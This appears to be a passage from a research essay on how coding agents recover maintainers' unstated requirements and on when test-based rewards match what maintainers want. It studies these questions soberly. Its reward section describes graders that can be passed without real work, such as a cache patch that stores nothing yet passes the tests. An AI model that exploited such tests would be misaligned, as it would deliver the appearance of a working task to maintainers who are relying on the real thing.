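A search for counterexamples can show that a pattern is consistent, but not that anybody wants it. Developers may have copied it from one function to the next without thinking, or left it alone because they had no time to change it.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) studied a general form of this problem in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. Their example again has a robot with a vase in its path and an instruction that doesn't mention the vase, but here a person, Alice, lived in the room before the robot arrived. Alice could easily have broken the vase while moving around, but it is still intact, so the robot can infer that she cares about it. The room also has a carpet, which looks the same whether or not Alice walked on it, so the robot can't infer anything about her wishes from its condition.

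Their algorithm makes this reasoning precise. It describes what Alice cares about by a set of weights θ and assumes that she usually, though not always, chooses actions that serve those weights. If s₀ is the state the robot finds, the probability of finding it is

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

where the sum runs over every possible history τ that ends in s₀. The algorithm looks for the θ that makes this probability highest. A feature of the room is therefore evidence of a preference only to the extent that the room would probably look different if Alice did not have it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a carpet that does show wear. If it is pristine, people have probably avoided walking on it, and the robot should too.

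The same test works for code. Tiktoken's repair is good evidence of what the maintainers want, because a programmer is very unlikely to have written it by accident and the comment gives the reason for it. The behaviour of Jinja's filters is good evidence too, partly because it survived a reorganisation in which developers could easily have dropped it. The order of functions in a file is weak evidence, since they might be in that order even if no one cared.

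Several limits that Shah and colleagues found also have counterparts in software. In one experiment, the vase stood far from any route Alice would take, so the algorithm learned almost nothing about it and the robot broke it. In the same way, if nobody has touched a piece of code since its author wrote it, its survival is weak evidence that the maintainers value it.

In another experiment, a toy train ran around a track by itself. The algorithm correctly gave no weight to the train's position, but only because the researchers had specified how the room behaves without human intervention. An agent reading a repository has to work out for itself which regularities come from people's decisions and which come from a code generator or a copied template.

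Neglect is the hardest case. When the algorithm assumed that Alice had been in the room for much longer than she had, it became better at inferring what to avoid but worse at inferring what she wanted done. Because she had collected only two apples in all that time, it inferred that she did not care much for them. By the same reasoning, the maintainers of a module that has had no tests for ten years must not want tests. More likely, they lacked the time to write tests and would still ask a new contributor for them.

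Shah and colleagues also point out that preferences inferred this way usually favour leaving things as they are, while the task requires some change. In the scikit-learn case, any earlier deprecations in the code would have been better evidence of what the maintainers wanted than the fact that the unused argument was still there.

All of these experiments took place in small simulated grids. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to simulated robots, which learned a skill from a single observed state. Neither study involved software, so they provide a way to reason about code but no evidence that agents do it well. Unlike Alice's room, a repository also has comments and commit messages, which sometimes give the reason for a choice.

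### What people change in agents' pull requests

Real pull requests give some idea of how much work it takes to fix missed conventions. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between February and April 2025. Maintainers merged 475, 214 of them after revisions, which the researchers classified by hand. Bug fixes appeared in 47.7% of the revised pull requests, documentation changes in 29.0%, refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) in 27.1% and style changes in 23.4%. One pull request could fall into several categories.

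Style revisions typically corrected names, formatting, or unused or misordered imports. In one refactoring, a reviewer moved duplicated start-up code into a shared module. Another 21.0% of the revised pull requests needed housekeeping such as a new version number or release notes, much like Jinja's missing changelog entry. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that a good part of the revision work comes from not meeting teams' expectations rather than from functional errors.

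That conclusion is plausible, but the figures don't establish how often agents broke a convention. The researchers counted every commit after the first as a revision, whether or not a reviewer had asked for it, and a refactoring may reflect one person's taste. Style revisions affected 50 pull requests, about one in ten of those merged. The figures also don't show that agents break conventions more often than people do. Maintainers merged 54.9% of the accepted agent pull requests without revision and 58.5% of comparable human ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study did not classify the revisions to human work, and the agents it tested are more than a year old.

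### Instruction files

Watanabe and colleagues recommend that developers put their conventions in a file for the agent to read, usually named AGENTS.md or, for Claude Code, CLAUDE.md. A short sample in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) gives the commands for installing and testing the project, the import style to use, and an instruction to run single tests rather than the whole set. Once the agent receives a file that states a convention, that convention is no longer wholly tacit.

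Some tools also limit which folders these files apply to. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces the standing instructions of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Under these instructions, Codex must follow an AGENTS.md file when it edits anything in the same folder or the folders below it. If two files conflict, the one in the deeper folder takes priority, and a direct request from the user overrides both.

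Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories and found one or both files in 26.3% of them, so most projects still leave agents to find conventions elsewhere. Even a project with a file may leave many conventions out. About 74% of these sets of instructions included a rule on code conventions or quality, but that figure is approximate because a language model assigned the topics and a human reviewer agreed with the choices only about half the time. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) analyzes the rules that developers wrote for their own agents, and one category consists of instructions to learn the right patterns from existing code.

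The files have two weaknesses as records of what maintainers want. In Zarzycki's sample, 74.0% of the instructions give no reason, which makes it harder for an agent to recognise an exception the author did not foresee. About a third of the instruction sets show signs that some of the text came from a tool, another project or an AI system. Developers edited most of the files afterwards, but a rule that a generator inferred from the code may be one that no maintainer chose.

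In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) linked 621 versions of such files to 6,541 commits by agents and wrote scripts to check individual instructions. Agents complied more often than not, but the instructions divided sharply into those they followed consistently and those they never followed. Stating a convention therefore does not guarantee that an agent will follow it.

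Instruction files have not consistently raised task success. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files. The developers' files improved the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21), and raised costs by up to 19%. Agents did slightly worse with files generated by a language model than with no file. The agents did not ignore the instructions, since they used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise.

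Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result with 17 tasks and 288 runs. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of its attempts without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. Khatri inspected the near misses and found that the agents had usually lacked the skill to implement the change, not a fact about the project. The study is too small to be conclusive, since Khatri estimates that it would detect a true effect of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time.

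Both studies also defined success as passing tests. Gloaguen and colleagues had a language model write new tests that were meant to accept any implementation that resolved the described task. A patch could pass while ignoring every convention in the file, and would get no extra credit for following them. The results are therefore compatible with the gains in compliance that He and colleagues measured, and Gloaguen and colleagues consider the files useful for specifying unusual practices. An agent trained on such tests would have little incentive to read the file for its conventions unless the grader also checked them separately or scored them with a rubric.

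## Missing requirements an agent can recover, ask about or only guess

An inferable requirement is unstated, but a careful reader could work it out from the task description and the repository, perhaps with some general knowledge of programming. A convention that an agent can find in the code is one example. *REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from Django, a framework for building websites, in which the fix had to handle files ending in ".Z". The issue did not mention that Python's standard library calls the compression format of these files "compress". An agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 assumed that the name was "Z", and its patch was wrong. It could have found the real name by calling the library function once. When another agent first explored the code and wrote out the missing details, the same model produced a correct patch.

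Other requirements are not in the repository, but a person knows them or an older message contains them. The scikit-learn issue leaves open whether to repair the unused argument or deprecate it. The code may not settle the question either, but a maintainer could have answered it in one line.

The agent may also be unable to get the answer. For instance, nobody could have supplied the warning's exact wording when the user opened the scikit-learn issue. If the maintainers have no preference, they should accept any reasonable choice. If they have one but left no record of it, and the agent can't contact them, the agent can only guess.

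Two benchmarks give a rough idea of how often each situation arises. *RepoMAS* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) breaks 90 tasks, each asking for a plan to change a GitHub project, into 539 requirements. The requests state 90 of these, and a reader could infer another 164 from the request or from standard knowledge. The remaining 285 typically come to light only when someone inspects the evidence or tries out a solution. Song and colleagues built these tasks to have missing requirements, so ordinary issues may omit less. Their annotators also consulted pull requests and project history, so some of the 285 may not be recoverable from the files the agent receives.

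*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers requests that grow over time. In one task, a user of the drawing program Excalidraw gets a menu that creates connected shapes, then asks for the connectors to reroute when someone drags a shape. The 61 tasks contained 147 groups of later requirements. Earlier requests pointed towards 42 of these groups, but they fixed the exact behaviour for only 16, where building it early also carried little risk. Another 85 depended on new information from the user or on a discovery made along the way. Many of these are wishes people formed later, so they fall outside the original task's tacit intent.

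A test that sorts requirements without relying on anyone's opinion would be useful. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, treats an unstated requirement as inferable if most attempts, pooled across all agents, implement it without being told. Success is good evidence that agents can infer the requirement, but failure is harder to interpret because agents may recognise a requirement and skip it. Tests give no credit for behaviour they don't check, and the standing instructions often call for minimal changes.

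### What real issues leave out

Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RPG*, studied what users left out of real issues. From more than 2,000 pairs of an issue and a merged pull request, they selected 163 tasks in 31 Python and Java projects. They also interviewed ten engineers from Fortune Global 500 technology companies about what developers need to know before writing code and which omissions most often lead to a wrong implementation. They used the answers to define six categories of missing information.

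AI agents based on GPT-5.4 then read each issue, repository and merged pull request, and wrote questions and answers about important details missing from the issue. Another agent checked every answer against the repository, the merged patch and a reference plan, and two of the researchers reviewed the results. Tasks had an average of 4.53 missing details. Of these, 1.21 concerned functional intent (what the change should and should not affect), 0.99 interfaces and protocols, 0.72 technical context, 0.60 business meaning, 0.54 the meaning of data structures, and 0.47 code structure and naming.

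Their worked example comes from OpenRefine, a tool for cleaning up messy data that can import tables from tab-separated (TSV) and comma-separated (CSV) text files. According to the issue, TSV import removed leading and trailing spaces from values even when the user had turned trimming off. The reference question is whether the fix should change how all such imports treat spaces, and the answer is that it must affect only TSV, not CSV. The merged patch adds two lines to the TSV settings that tell the parsing library to keep those spaces.

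This requirement seems reasonable, and a careful agent could infer it. The issue is only about TSV, and a change to CSV import could alter the data of users who had not reported any problem. But the reference answer goes further by making unchanged CSV behaviour mandatory. The merged patch shows that the maintainers accepted a narrow fix, not that they would have refused a wider one. If CSV import had the same fault, they might have welcomed a fix to both. To find out, one would need to know how CSV import behaved at the time, or ask a maintainer.

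The same doubt applies to the whole method. Checking a reference answer against the merged patch can catch an invented requirement, but it can't separate what the maintainers required from what one author happened to choose. The checking agent did look for answers that revealed implementation details, which should remove some of the incidental choices. But Zhou and colleagues did not ask the projects' maintainers or test whether someone could work out each answer from the issue and the earlier code alone. An agent may therefore be able to infer some of the 4.53 points and may need to ask about others, and some may be free choices.

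Zhou and colleagues ran three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) with six models each, twice on every task. On average, 31.5% of the runs passed all the tests, and the best combination, OpenCode with Kimi K3, reached 49.7%. For each failed run, GPT-5.6 Sol compared the record of the agent's work with the reference answers and identified the earliest stage where the agent went wrong. Depending on the agent and model, 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs failed first at understanding the requirements, 5.5% to 17.8% at planning and 7.4% to 37.4% at writing the code.

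People agreed with the model's choice of stage in 46 of 50 failed runs. The sample is small, so the true rate of agreement could be from about 81% to 97%. This agreement shows only that people and the model apply the reference answers in the same way. If a reference answer records one author's choice, both will count a different choice as an error. Naming the earliest stage also biases the results toward requirements failures, because requirements come first. An agent that overlooked a minor requirement and then made a fatal coding error may count as a requirements failure.

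Another difficulty is that the model can only judge what an agent wrote or did. On average, OpenCode's records covered 43.8% of the reference points about where to make the change and 24.8% of those about constraints and validation. Claude Code's covered 79.7% and 41.6%. Yet OpenCode resolved slightly more tasks, 33.0% versus 32.8%. Either many of the reference points were unnecessary for a correct patch, or OpenCode considered them without writing them down. It is safe to conclude that agents often miss things that real issues leave out, but the exact share of failures this causes is uncertain.

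Coverage of the missing requirements was lowest for details close to the code. Claude Code's lowest coverage was 54.2%, for structure and naming. Codex covered about 42% of the requirements in that category and about 42% of those on the meaning of data structures. The weak results on structure and naming are consistent with the low compliance with contribution conventions that He and colleagues measured with RepoNormBench.

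### Giving the agent someone to ask

In SWE-RPG, the agent works alone. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) let agents ask questions in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, later published at ICLR 2026 as *Ambig-SWE*. They test agents on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified in three settings. In the "full" setting, the agent receives the complete issue. In the "hidden" setting, it receives a summary by GPT-4o, which was told to leave out anything that would let an agent solve the problem. In the "interaction" setting, the agent receives the same summary but can question a simulated user, also played by GPT-4o, who has the complete issue. The agent is told that the user is holding back useful details and that it must ask for them.

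All six models in the study did significantly better in the interaction setting than in the hidden setting, and significantly worse than in the full setting. Claude Haiku 3.5 resolved 26.8% of the issues with interaction. This was 74% more than in the hidden setting (implying roughly 15%) and about 80% of its result in the full setting (implying roughly 34%). Claude Sonnet 3.5 resolved 39.6% with interaction, also about 80% of its full-setting result. Two weaker models, DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1 70B, reached only 59% and 54% of their full-setting results.

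Part of the gain may come from help that a real user would rarely give, since the simulated user also had the developers' discussion of the issue and a list of the files to change. Haiku obtained file locations in about a quarter of the tasks and resolved 36.9% of those, compared with 24.8% of the rest. This comparison is rough because the two groups of tasks may differ in difficulty. Still, 24.8% is well above 15%, which suggests that answers about the expected behaviour helped too. But DeepSeek-V2 did worse than in the hidden setting when it had not learned the file locations.

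*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) uses the same 500 issues but gives the simulated user less information. The user knows the complete issue, but not the developers' comments, the tests or the solution. The conversation starts with a short message based on the issue's title, from which a language model has removed critical details. The researchers reviewed every opening message and changed 13% of them.

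A standard agent resolved 32.9% of these tasks on average across four models. Telling the agent to resolve ambiguities by asking the user raised this to 44.1%. A third version, which keeps a list of what it knows and marks the gaps as unknown, reached 46.9%. To check that the answers mattered, King and Flanigan reran this version on 50 tasks with a user who answered every question by saying they were unavailable. GPT-5-mini's resolution rate fell from 68% to 40%, GPT-5's from 58% to 44%, and the other two models' by 10 and 12 percentage points. Because this user had no list of files to hand over, the drops are better evidence than the earlier study's that asking about behaviour helps.

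In one of the tasks, the user wanted a function to accept either a set (a collection without duplicates) or no value. Two agents asked which types the function should accept, but only one considered how to handle other types. It proposed converting other collections into sets, and the user replied that the function should raise an error. The other agent assumed that callers would always pass a set, and its patch didn't check the type. The first agent's proposal was wrong but still useful, because it gave the user something specific to correct.

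Both studies create gaps by removing text from the issue, so they measure how well an agent recovers information that the issue originally contained. Tacit intent is harder to recover because it was never in the issue. If an agent asked King and Flanigan's simulated user whether scikit-learn should deprecate the unused argument, the user would not know, because the decision is not in the issue. The user in the earlier study might know if the developers had discussed it there. SWE-RPG has more natural omissions, but the agent has nobody to ask about them. None of the three studies lets an agent question the maintainers who will judge its patch.

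### Noticing that something is missing

Vijayvargiya and colleagues separately tested whether agents notice that information is missing, which an agent required to ask doesn't need to do. They gave agents either a complete issue or a summary and made questions optional. The ideal agent would ask about every summary and never about a complete issue. The researchers tried three instructions, ranging from a neutral permission to ask to a warning that success depended on having all the details. The table shows how often each model made the right choice. An agent that never asked, or always did, would score 50%.

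| Model | Neutral | Moderate encouragement | Strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Qwen 3 Coder never asked any questions. With moderate encouragement, Llama asked questions on 95% of the complete issues and 91% of the summaries, so it asked about as often when it had no need to. Claude Sonnet 4 did best. With strong encouragement, it asked unnecessary questions on 3% of the complete issues and failed to ask any on 18% of the summaries. When the instructions did not mention questions, the models almost never asked any.

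These figures probably overstate how well the models notice missing information, because a summary stripped of all detail looks very different from a full bug report. Noticing that an otherwise detailed issue omits one decision should be much harder. However, the study counted only questions in an agent's first three turns, so an agent that read the code first and asked later would have counted as a miss. The models are also old. King and Flanigan cite more recent work on real coding sessions, in which agents asked for clarification only 1–2% of the time while users corrected or rejected their output 44% of the time.

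The questions varied in usefulness. For an issue in astropy, a library for astronomers, Haiku asked where in the repository a certain class was, which a text search would have found. Llama asked about known workarounds, but the user had no information about them. The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and then asked about what they could not find there. Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per task and got nearly as much information as Qwen 3 Coder, which asked about six when it had to ask.

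### Recovering requirements from old messages

Sometimes people have already stated the missing requirement in a conversation that the agent can read. In *Take It from Here*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can take over a project partway through. They used message histories from 44 projects that produced software, documents or circuit boards. For each of 349 requests, the agent received the earlier messages, about 190 on average, and had to find the requirements that still applied and update them.

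GPT-6 Astra found 92% of the messages that the reference answers marked as relevant (its recall), but only 23% of the messages it selected were relevant (its precision). GPT-5.6 Terra had a higher precision, 43%, but found only 67% of the relevant messages. High recall matters more if the agent can filter out the irrelevant messages afterwards. The later results suggest that it often can't. GPT-6 Astra identified 67% of the relevant requirements, and for those it scored only 0.28 out of 1 on getting the specific settings right.

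The agents then had to decide whether they knew enough to act. In 312 of the 349 cases, the reference answer was to act and write out the full set of updated requirements. None of the six models produced a completely correct set in any of these cases. A single wrong field was enough to fail, but scores with partial credit were also low, at 0.17 out of 1 for Claude Opus 5.5 and lower for the others. In one case, a client asked to move a battery connector to the back of a circuit board. Opus 5.5 correctly listed the existing layout requirements, including eight mounting holes, but then left the whole mechanical layout out of its updated version, even though the client had not withdrawn any of it.

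GPT-6 Astra correctly chose to act in only 178 of the 312 cases, and Opus 5.5 in 256. Reluctance to ask may therefore depend on the setting. These agents had to choose explicitly between acting and asking for clarification, and they could not open the project's files when unsure.

Wang and colleagues also had the agents carry out 37 of the requests and tested the results. With the full history, an average of 4.95% of attempts passed every check. When the researchers supplied the correct updated requirements, the figure rose only to 8.11%. They conclude that agents struggle to implement a change even when they know what the client wants. With the correct requirements, 96% of the projects still built correctly and 91% kept their earlier behaviour, which the researchers take as a sign that the agents recognised what should stay the same.

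That last inference is doubtful, because every project passed both of these checks before the agent touched it. An agent that changed nothing would score 100% on them and zero on the requested change, which is how Claude Sonnet 5 scored. The low success rate is also hard to explain by lack of skill alone. GPT-6 Astra passed the tests for the requested change in 13.5% of these tasks when it had the correct requirements, but it completed 59% of Feng and colleagues' tasks when it received all the requirements at the start. The takeover tasks may be harder, or their tests may check details that the supplied requirements do not contain. All 37 takeover tasks come from only seven projects, so either explanation is possible.

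### When is it better to ask?

A question is worth asking if it is likely to prevent a mistake that costs more than the question does. Suppose an agent's best guess has a probability p of leading to a refusal, and the person it can ask has a probability a of knowing the right answer. If a refused patch costs L and a question costs c, mostly in that person's time, asking is worthwhile when

p × a × L > c

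This assumes that the agent will follow a correct answer and otherwise use its guess. For Jinja's changelog entry, p is close to zero once the agent has read the contribution guide, so a question would waste the maintainer's time. Whether to deprecate scikit-learn's argument is a better question, because the agent could easily choose wrongly and the maintainers would know the answer. The user who reported the problem probably wouldn't, since they asked in the issue whether they had missed something. The wording of the warning isn't worth asking anyone about.

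Whether an agent should ask first also depends on the size of the change. A maintainer can read a two-line patch about as quickly as a question, so the agent may do better to submit the patch and state its assumption. People also recognise some requirements only when they see a violation, as Naur's compiler programmers did, and a small patch gives them something to react to. A change of several hundred lines built on the wrong assumption wastes much more work, so it makes sense to ask first.

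A long list of questions can take up the reader's time and still leave the important one unanswered. King and Flanigan describe a task that an engineer could finish in under 15 minutes, where GPT-5-mini sent two useful questions and GPT-5 sent a long list. The simulated user answered only two items on the list. GPT-5 did not follow up on the important question, how to handle improper inputs, and wrote a patch that ignored them when it should have raised an error.

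The hardest part for the agent is estimating p. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) proposes searching for unusual cases where two plausible readings of the requirements prescribe different behaviour, then asking about those cases. A related method generates several programs from the same request and asks a question wherever they behave differently. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that this method leads to many unnecessary questions, because programs can also differ through bugs, while agents that decide for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary ones. Using a separate agent to look for missing information may help. In *Ask or Assume* (2026), a system that separated this search from the coding resolved 69.4% of a set of tasks with incomplete descriptions, compared with 61.2% for a single agent using the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

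Agents can usually use an answer once they have it. In Feng and colleagues' benchmark, when users supplied previously unavailable information, agents implemented the new behaviour on the first attempt in 77.3% of cases, although some of those attempts left earlier requirements unfinished.

### One attempt and nobody to ask

Tasks in the SWE-bench format give the agent one attempt and no one to consult. They can measure whether an agent finds an inferable requirement, provided that the tests check it and accept every reasonable way of meeting it, but not whether the agent knows which of its decisions are guesses. An agent that stops to ask a sensible question submits no patch and scores zero, the same as one that confidently does the wrong thing. *HiL Bench* compares how agents perform with full information, with no way to ask, and with a tool for asking a person. It similarly argues that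 SWE-bench and its descendants hide silent wrong guesses and even encourage them.

If the answer is not available to the agent at all, passing the task does not show skill. Suppose that a share u of a benchmark's tasks depend on a choice between k equally plausible options, and that the tests accept only one of them. Even an agent that solved everything else would then average

1 − u + u/k

If u, the share of tasks with a requirement the agent can only guess, is 20% and each guess is between two equally likely options, the agent can expect to score at most 90%. An agent that reliably scored higher would have to be getting the answers elsewhere, most likely from merged patches in its training data. A benchmark can raise this limit to 100% by dropping tasks whose descriptions lack necessary information, since OpenAI's auditors treat such missing information as a fault in the task. The benchmark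 then measures inference more cleanly but leaves out the cases where a good developer would have asked.

*SWE-Clar* (2026) keeps those situations and scores them separately. The agent first questions a simulated client who has the complete requirements, then builds the software without further help. Acceptance tests score the software, and a set of questions about the requirements scores what the agent learned. With both scores, researchers can tell whether an agent that did badly on the tests never found out what the client wanted, or knew and failed to build it.

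## When a reward matches what maintainers want

Even if an agent can find out exactly what the maintainers want, the grader may reward something else. For a given task, let W = 1 if the maintainers would want a patch, and W = 0 if they would refuse it or send it back. A patch still counts as wanted if a maintainer would add a missing changelog line and merge it. Let R = 1 if the grader rewards the patch and R = 0 if it doesn't. The reward is perfectly faithful if R = W for every patch an agent might submit.

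An imperfect reward has two error rates:

false acceptance rate: a = P(R = 1 | W = 0)

false rejection rate: b = P(R = 0 | W = 1)

Here *a* is the share of unwanted patches that earn the reward, and *b* is the share of wanted patches that don't. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, define the same two rates for programs that check answers to mathematics problems, and call the errors false positives and false negatives. Both rates depend on the grader and on which patches agents submit. If the tests don't catch one kind of mistake, *a* may still be low until agents begin to make that mistake.

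The rates also depend on what W stands for. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, point out that defining the correct reward is itself a choice. If a mathematics problem is meant to teach valid reasoning, accepting a right answer reached through flawed steps counts as a false acceptance.

### Faithful rewards and fair rewards

A reward is fair if the agent can find out everything the reward requires, either from the task description or by inference. Its faithfulness depends instead on what the maintainers want.

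Benchmark designers have mostly worried about fairness. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told reviewers to ignore the discussion below an issue and to look for tests that rely on details missing from the issue. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, ask whether the tests would pass every correct fix that competent developers might write after reading the description but not the tests or the original fix. They sort requirements into those the description specifies, those a convention or existing code settles, and those left open. Some tasks that people write from scratch are also unfair. *TestJack* lists 29 of the 113 tasks in one such benchmark, DeepSWE, as having at least one unstated requirement that most otherwise successful models skip.

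A reward can be both fair and faithful. In one task from *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks that depend on local languages and customs, the agent has to apply the Czech rules for non-breaking spaces, which keep certain words together on a line. The instruction shows only a few of the patterns, and the hidden tests include sentences that need others. The rules form a small, closed set, so an agent can work out the rest. A program that handles only the visible examples fails the tests, and nobody who needed correct Czech text would want it.

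A reward can also be fair but unfaithful. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a task to add a cache, a store of recent results, to an open-source project called Flipt. The tests check only what happens when something goes wrong, so a patch passes even if its function for reading from the cache always returns "false" and its function for writing does nothing, though no maintainer would want a cache that stores nothing.

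A reward can be faithful but unfair. Suppose the scikit-learn maintainers had decided in a private call to deprecate the unused argument, and the hidden test accepted any clear deprecation warning but rejected patches that made the argument work. The test would accept only the patches the maintainers wanted, but an agent that repaired the argument would fail because of a decision it could not have known about.

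Some rewards are neither fair nor faithful. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) repeats an example from an OpenAI audit, in which the task is to make the code checker pylint show type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a helper function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the issue. The maintainers probably would not have rejected a working patch for using another name.

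Auditors can often detect unfairness by reading the task, but they usually need to know more to detect unfaithfulness. Aggarwal and Hu discuss a Django form field that crashed when someone submitted an enormous year. The test requires the repaired code to return exactly "0-0-0". A patch that returned the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test. Aggarwal and Hu reasonably call the test overspecified. But if Django's maintainers had a reason to insist on "0-0-0", the test is faithful even though it is unfair.

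The two faults also need different repairs. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* repaired 119 tasks with unstated requirements, mostly by adding a short statement of what the tests already enforced, such as an exact value or string. Quoting the required warning in the scikit-learn description would make that reward fair, but the tests would still reject an equally clear warning in other words. Fewer agents would write such a warning if they had seen the required one, so the false rejection rate would probably fall even with the same tests.

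### An example with 1,000 patches

Suppose agents submit 1,000 patches and the maintainers would want 300 of them. One set of tests passes 95% of the wanted patches and 40% of the unwanted ones. A stricter set passes 50% of the wanted patches and 10% of the unwanted ones. These invented rates illustrate the tradeoff between rejecting wanted patches and accepting unwanted ones.

| Tests | Wanted patches rewarded (of 300) | Unwanted patches rewarded (of 700) | All rewarded patches | Share of rewarded patches that are wanted |
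|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 285 | 280 | 565 | 50% |
| Stricter | 150 | 70 | 220 | 68% |

With the looser tests, about half of the rewarded patches are ones the maintainers wouldn't want. A patch rewarded under the stricter tests is more likely to be wanted, but those tests reject half of the patches the maintainers would want.

The better set of tests depends partly on how harmful each kind of error is. If a false acceptance is x times as harmful as a false rejection, the total harm is 280x + 15 with the looser tests and 70x + 150 with the stricter ones. The stricter tests do less harm when x is above about 0.64. A company that merged every rewarded patch without reading it should therefore choose the stricter tests, since an unwanted change in its product is probably more harmful than the loss of a good one.

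The share of rewarded patches that maintainers want also depends on the agent. If a better agent submitted 1,000 patches and maintainers wanted 600 of them, the looser tests would reward 570 of the wanted patches and 160 of the unwanted ones. Maintainers would then want 78% of the rewarded patches, although the tests' error rates would be the same as before. A high share of wanted patches among those rewarded therefore doesn't by itself show that the tests are good.

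Loosening a strict test can also make it accept patches it should reject. Aggarwal and Hu had a language model rewrite strict tests so that they would accept other reasonable fixes. One rewritten pylint test accepts any absolute file path that names pylint. A correct fix passes, but so would a patch that used "/tmp/pylint", a path the issue gives no reason to accept.

### Whose wishes should W represent?

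*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several things an AI system could follow, including a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, and their interests. For a code contribution, W could represent what one maintainer wants at the time, the project's settled policy, what the maintainers would want on reflection, or what users need.

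Coding rewards usually match what maintainers want, but the two differed over a change to setuptools, a tool that builds Python packages. Some packages had a settings file with dashes in its option names, such as "description-file", where setuptools expected underscores. According to an old changelog entry, reproduced by Safety CLI, setuptools would convert the dashes and warn users for now, but future versions would not. On 23 March 2025, the maintainers merged a pull request that disallowed the dashed names (project history on GitHub, 2025).

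According to LWN, a news site that covers free software, the change immediately broke automated builds of many published packages. The conflict with the popular library Requests was known beforehand, and version 78.0.1 removed Requests from setuptools' own integration tests. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Setuptools 78.0.1 breaking package installation* (2025) reported that older or unmaintained packages were particularly affected. Version 78.0.2 postponed the change, and its changelog, as Linux From Scratch records it, advised switching before 2026.

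If W is what the maintainers wanted when they merged the pull request, the patch matches W. It also fits the project's settled policy, although the old changelog entry did not set a date. On reflection, though, the maintainers did not want it in that release. Users who had to install an unmaintained package needed the old behaviour, perhaps for much longer than the maintainers were willing to support it. A hidden test made from the merged change would presumably check that dashed names cause an error, so it would reward the patch that broke the builds.

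A maintainer's wish at the time is the easiest of these to observe, because a merge records it. However, it reflects the maintainer's mistakes and gaps in knowledge, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that a snapshot of someone's preferences can misrepresent their longer-term commitments. Settled policy is more stable, and an agent can often read it, so a reward based on policy is more likely to be fair. But policies leave a lot open, including the timing in the setuptools case.

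The preferences maintainers would have on reflection don't include mistakes caused by missing information. Gabriel objects that nobody can observe these preferences directly, so researchers have to correct the ones they do observe. If researchers correct too freely, they may overrule the maintainers while claiming to represent them.

What users want arguably matters too, since they have to live with the result. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly discusses whether only the person instructing an AI assistant should count or other people too. But users' needs conflict, and Gabriel notes that aligning AI with people's interests requires some way to weigh one person's claims against another's. In an open-source project, maintainers normally do this weighing, and they also do the work of supporting old behaviour.

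*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of these and not the final target. Similarly, a merge, a written policy and a later reversal can all be evidence about W, even if none is conclusive.

It is best to judge W by the standards and aims the maintainers had at the time of the issue, as in the definition of tacit intent, but to assume that they correctly understand what the patch does. Users count to the extent that the maintainers aim to serve them. By this standard, the setuptools patch was probably unwanted in that release, because the maintainers appear to have postponed the change over the broken builds, not because their aims had changed. This is uncertain because they went ahead despite the known conflict with Requests.

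If a project's maintainers neglect their users, a reward that matches what the maintainers want will also favour patches that neglect users. That is a reason to criticise the maintainers' aims, and perhaps to use a different reward, but the reward still matches those aims.

### Is it enough to rank patches correctly?

One objection is that R doesn't have to equal W, because training often depends only on comparisons. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the agent attempts the same task several times. The algorithm then converts each reward rᵢ into an "advantage":

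Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a grader gave every patch an extra half point, training would not change. A reward with errors might therefore work as long as patches that maintainers want tend to score higher than those they don't.

Cai and colleagues show when this holds on average. They assume that errors occur at random, at rates that depend only on whether the answer is right. For patches, the expected reward is then

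E[R | W] = a + (1 − a − b)W

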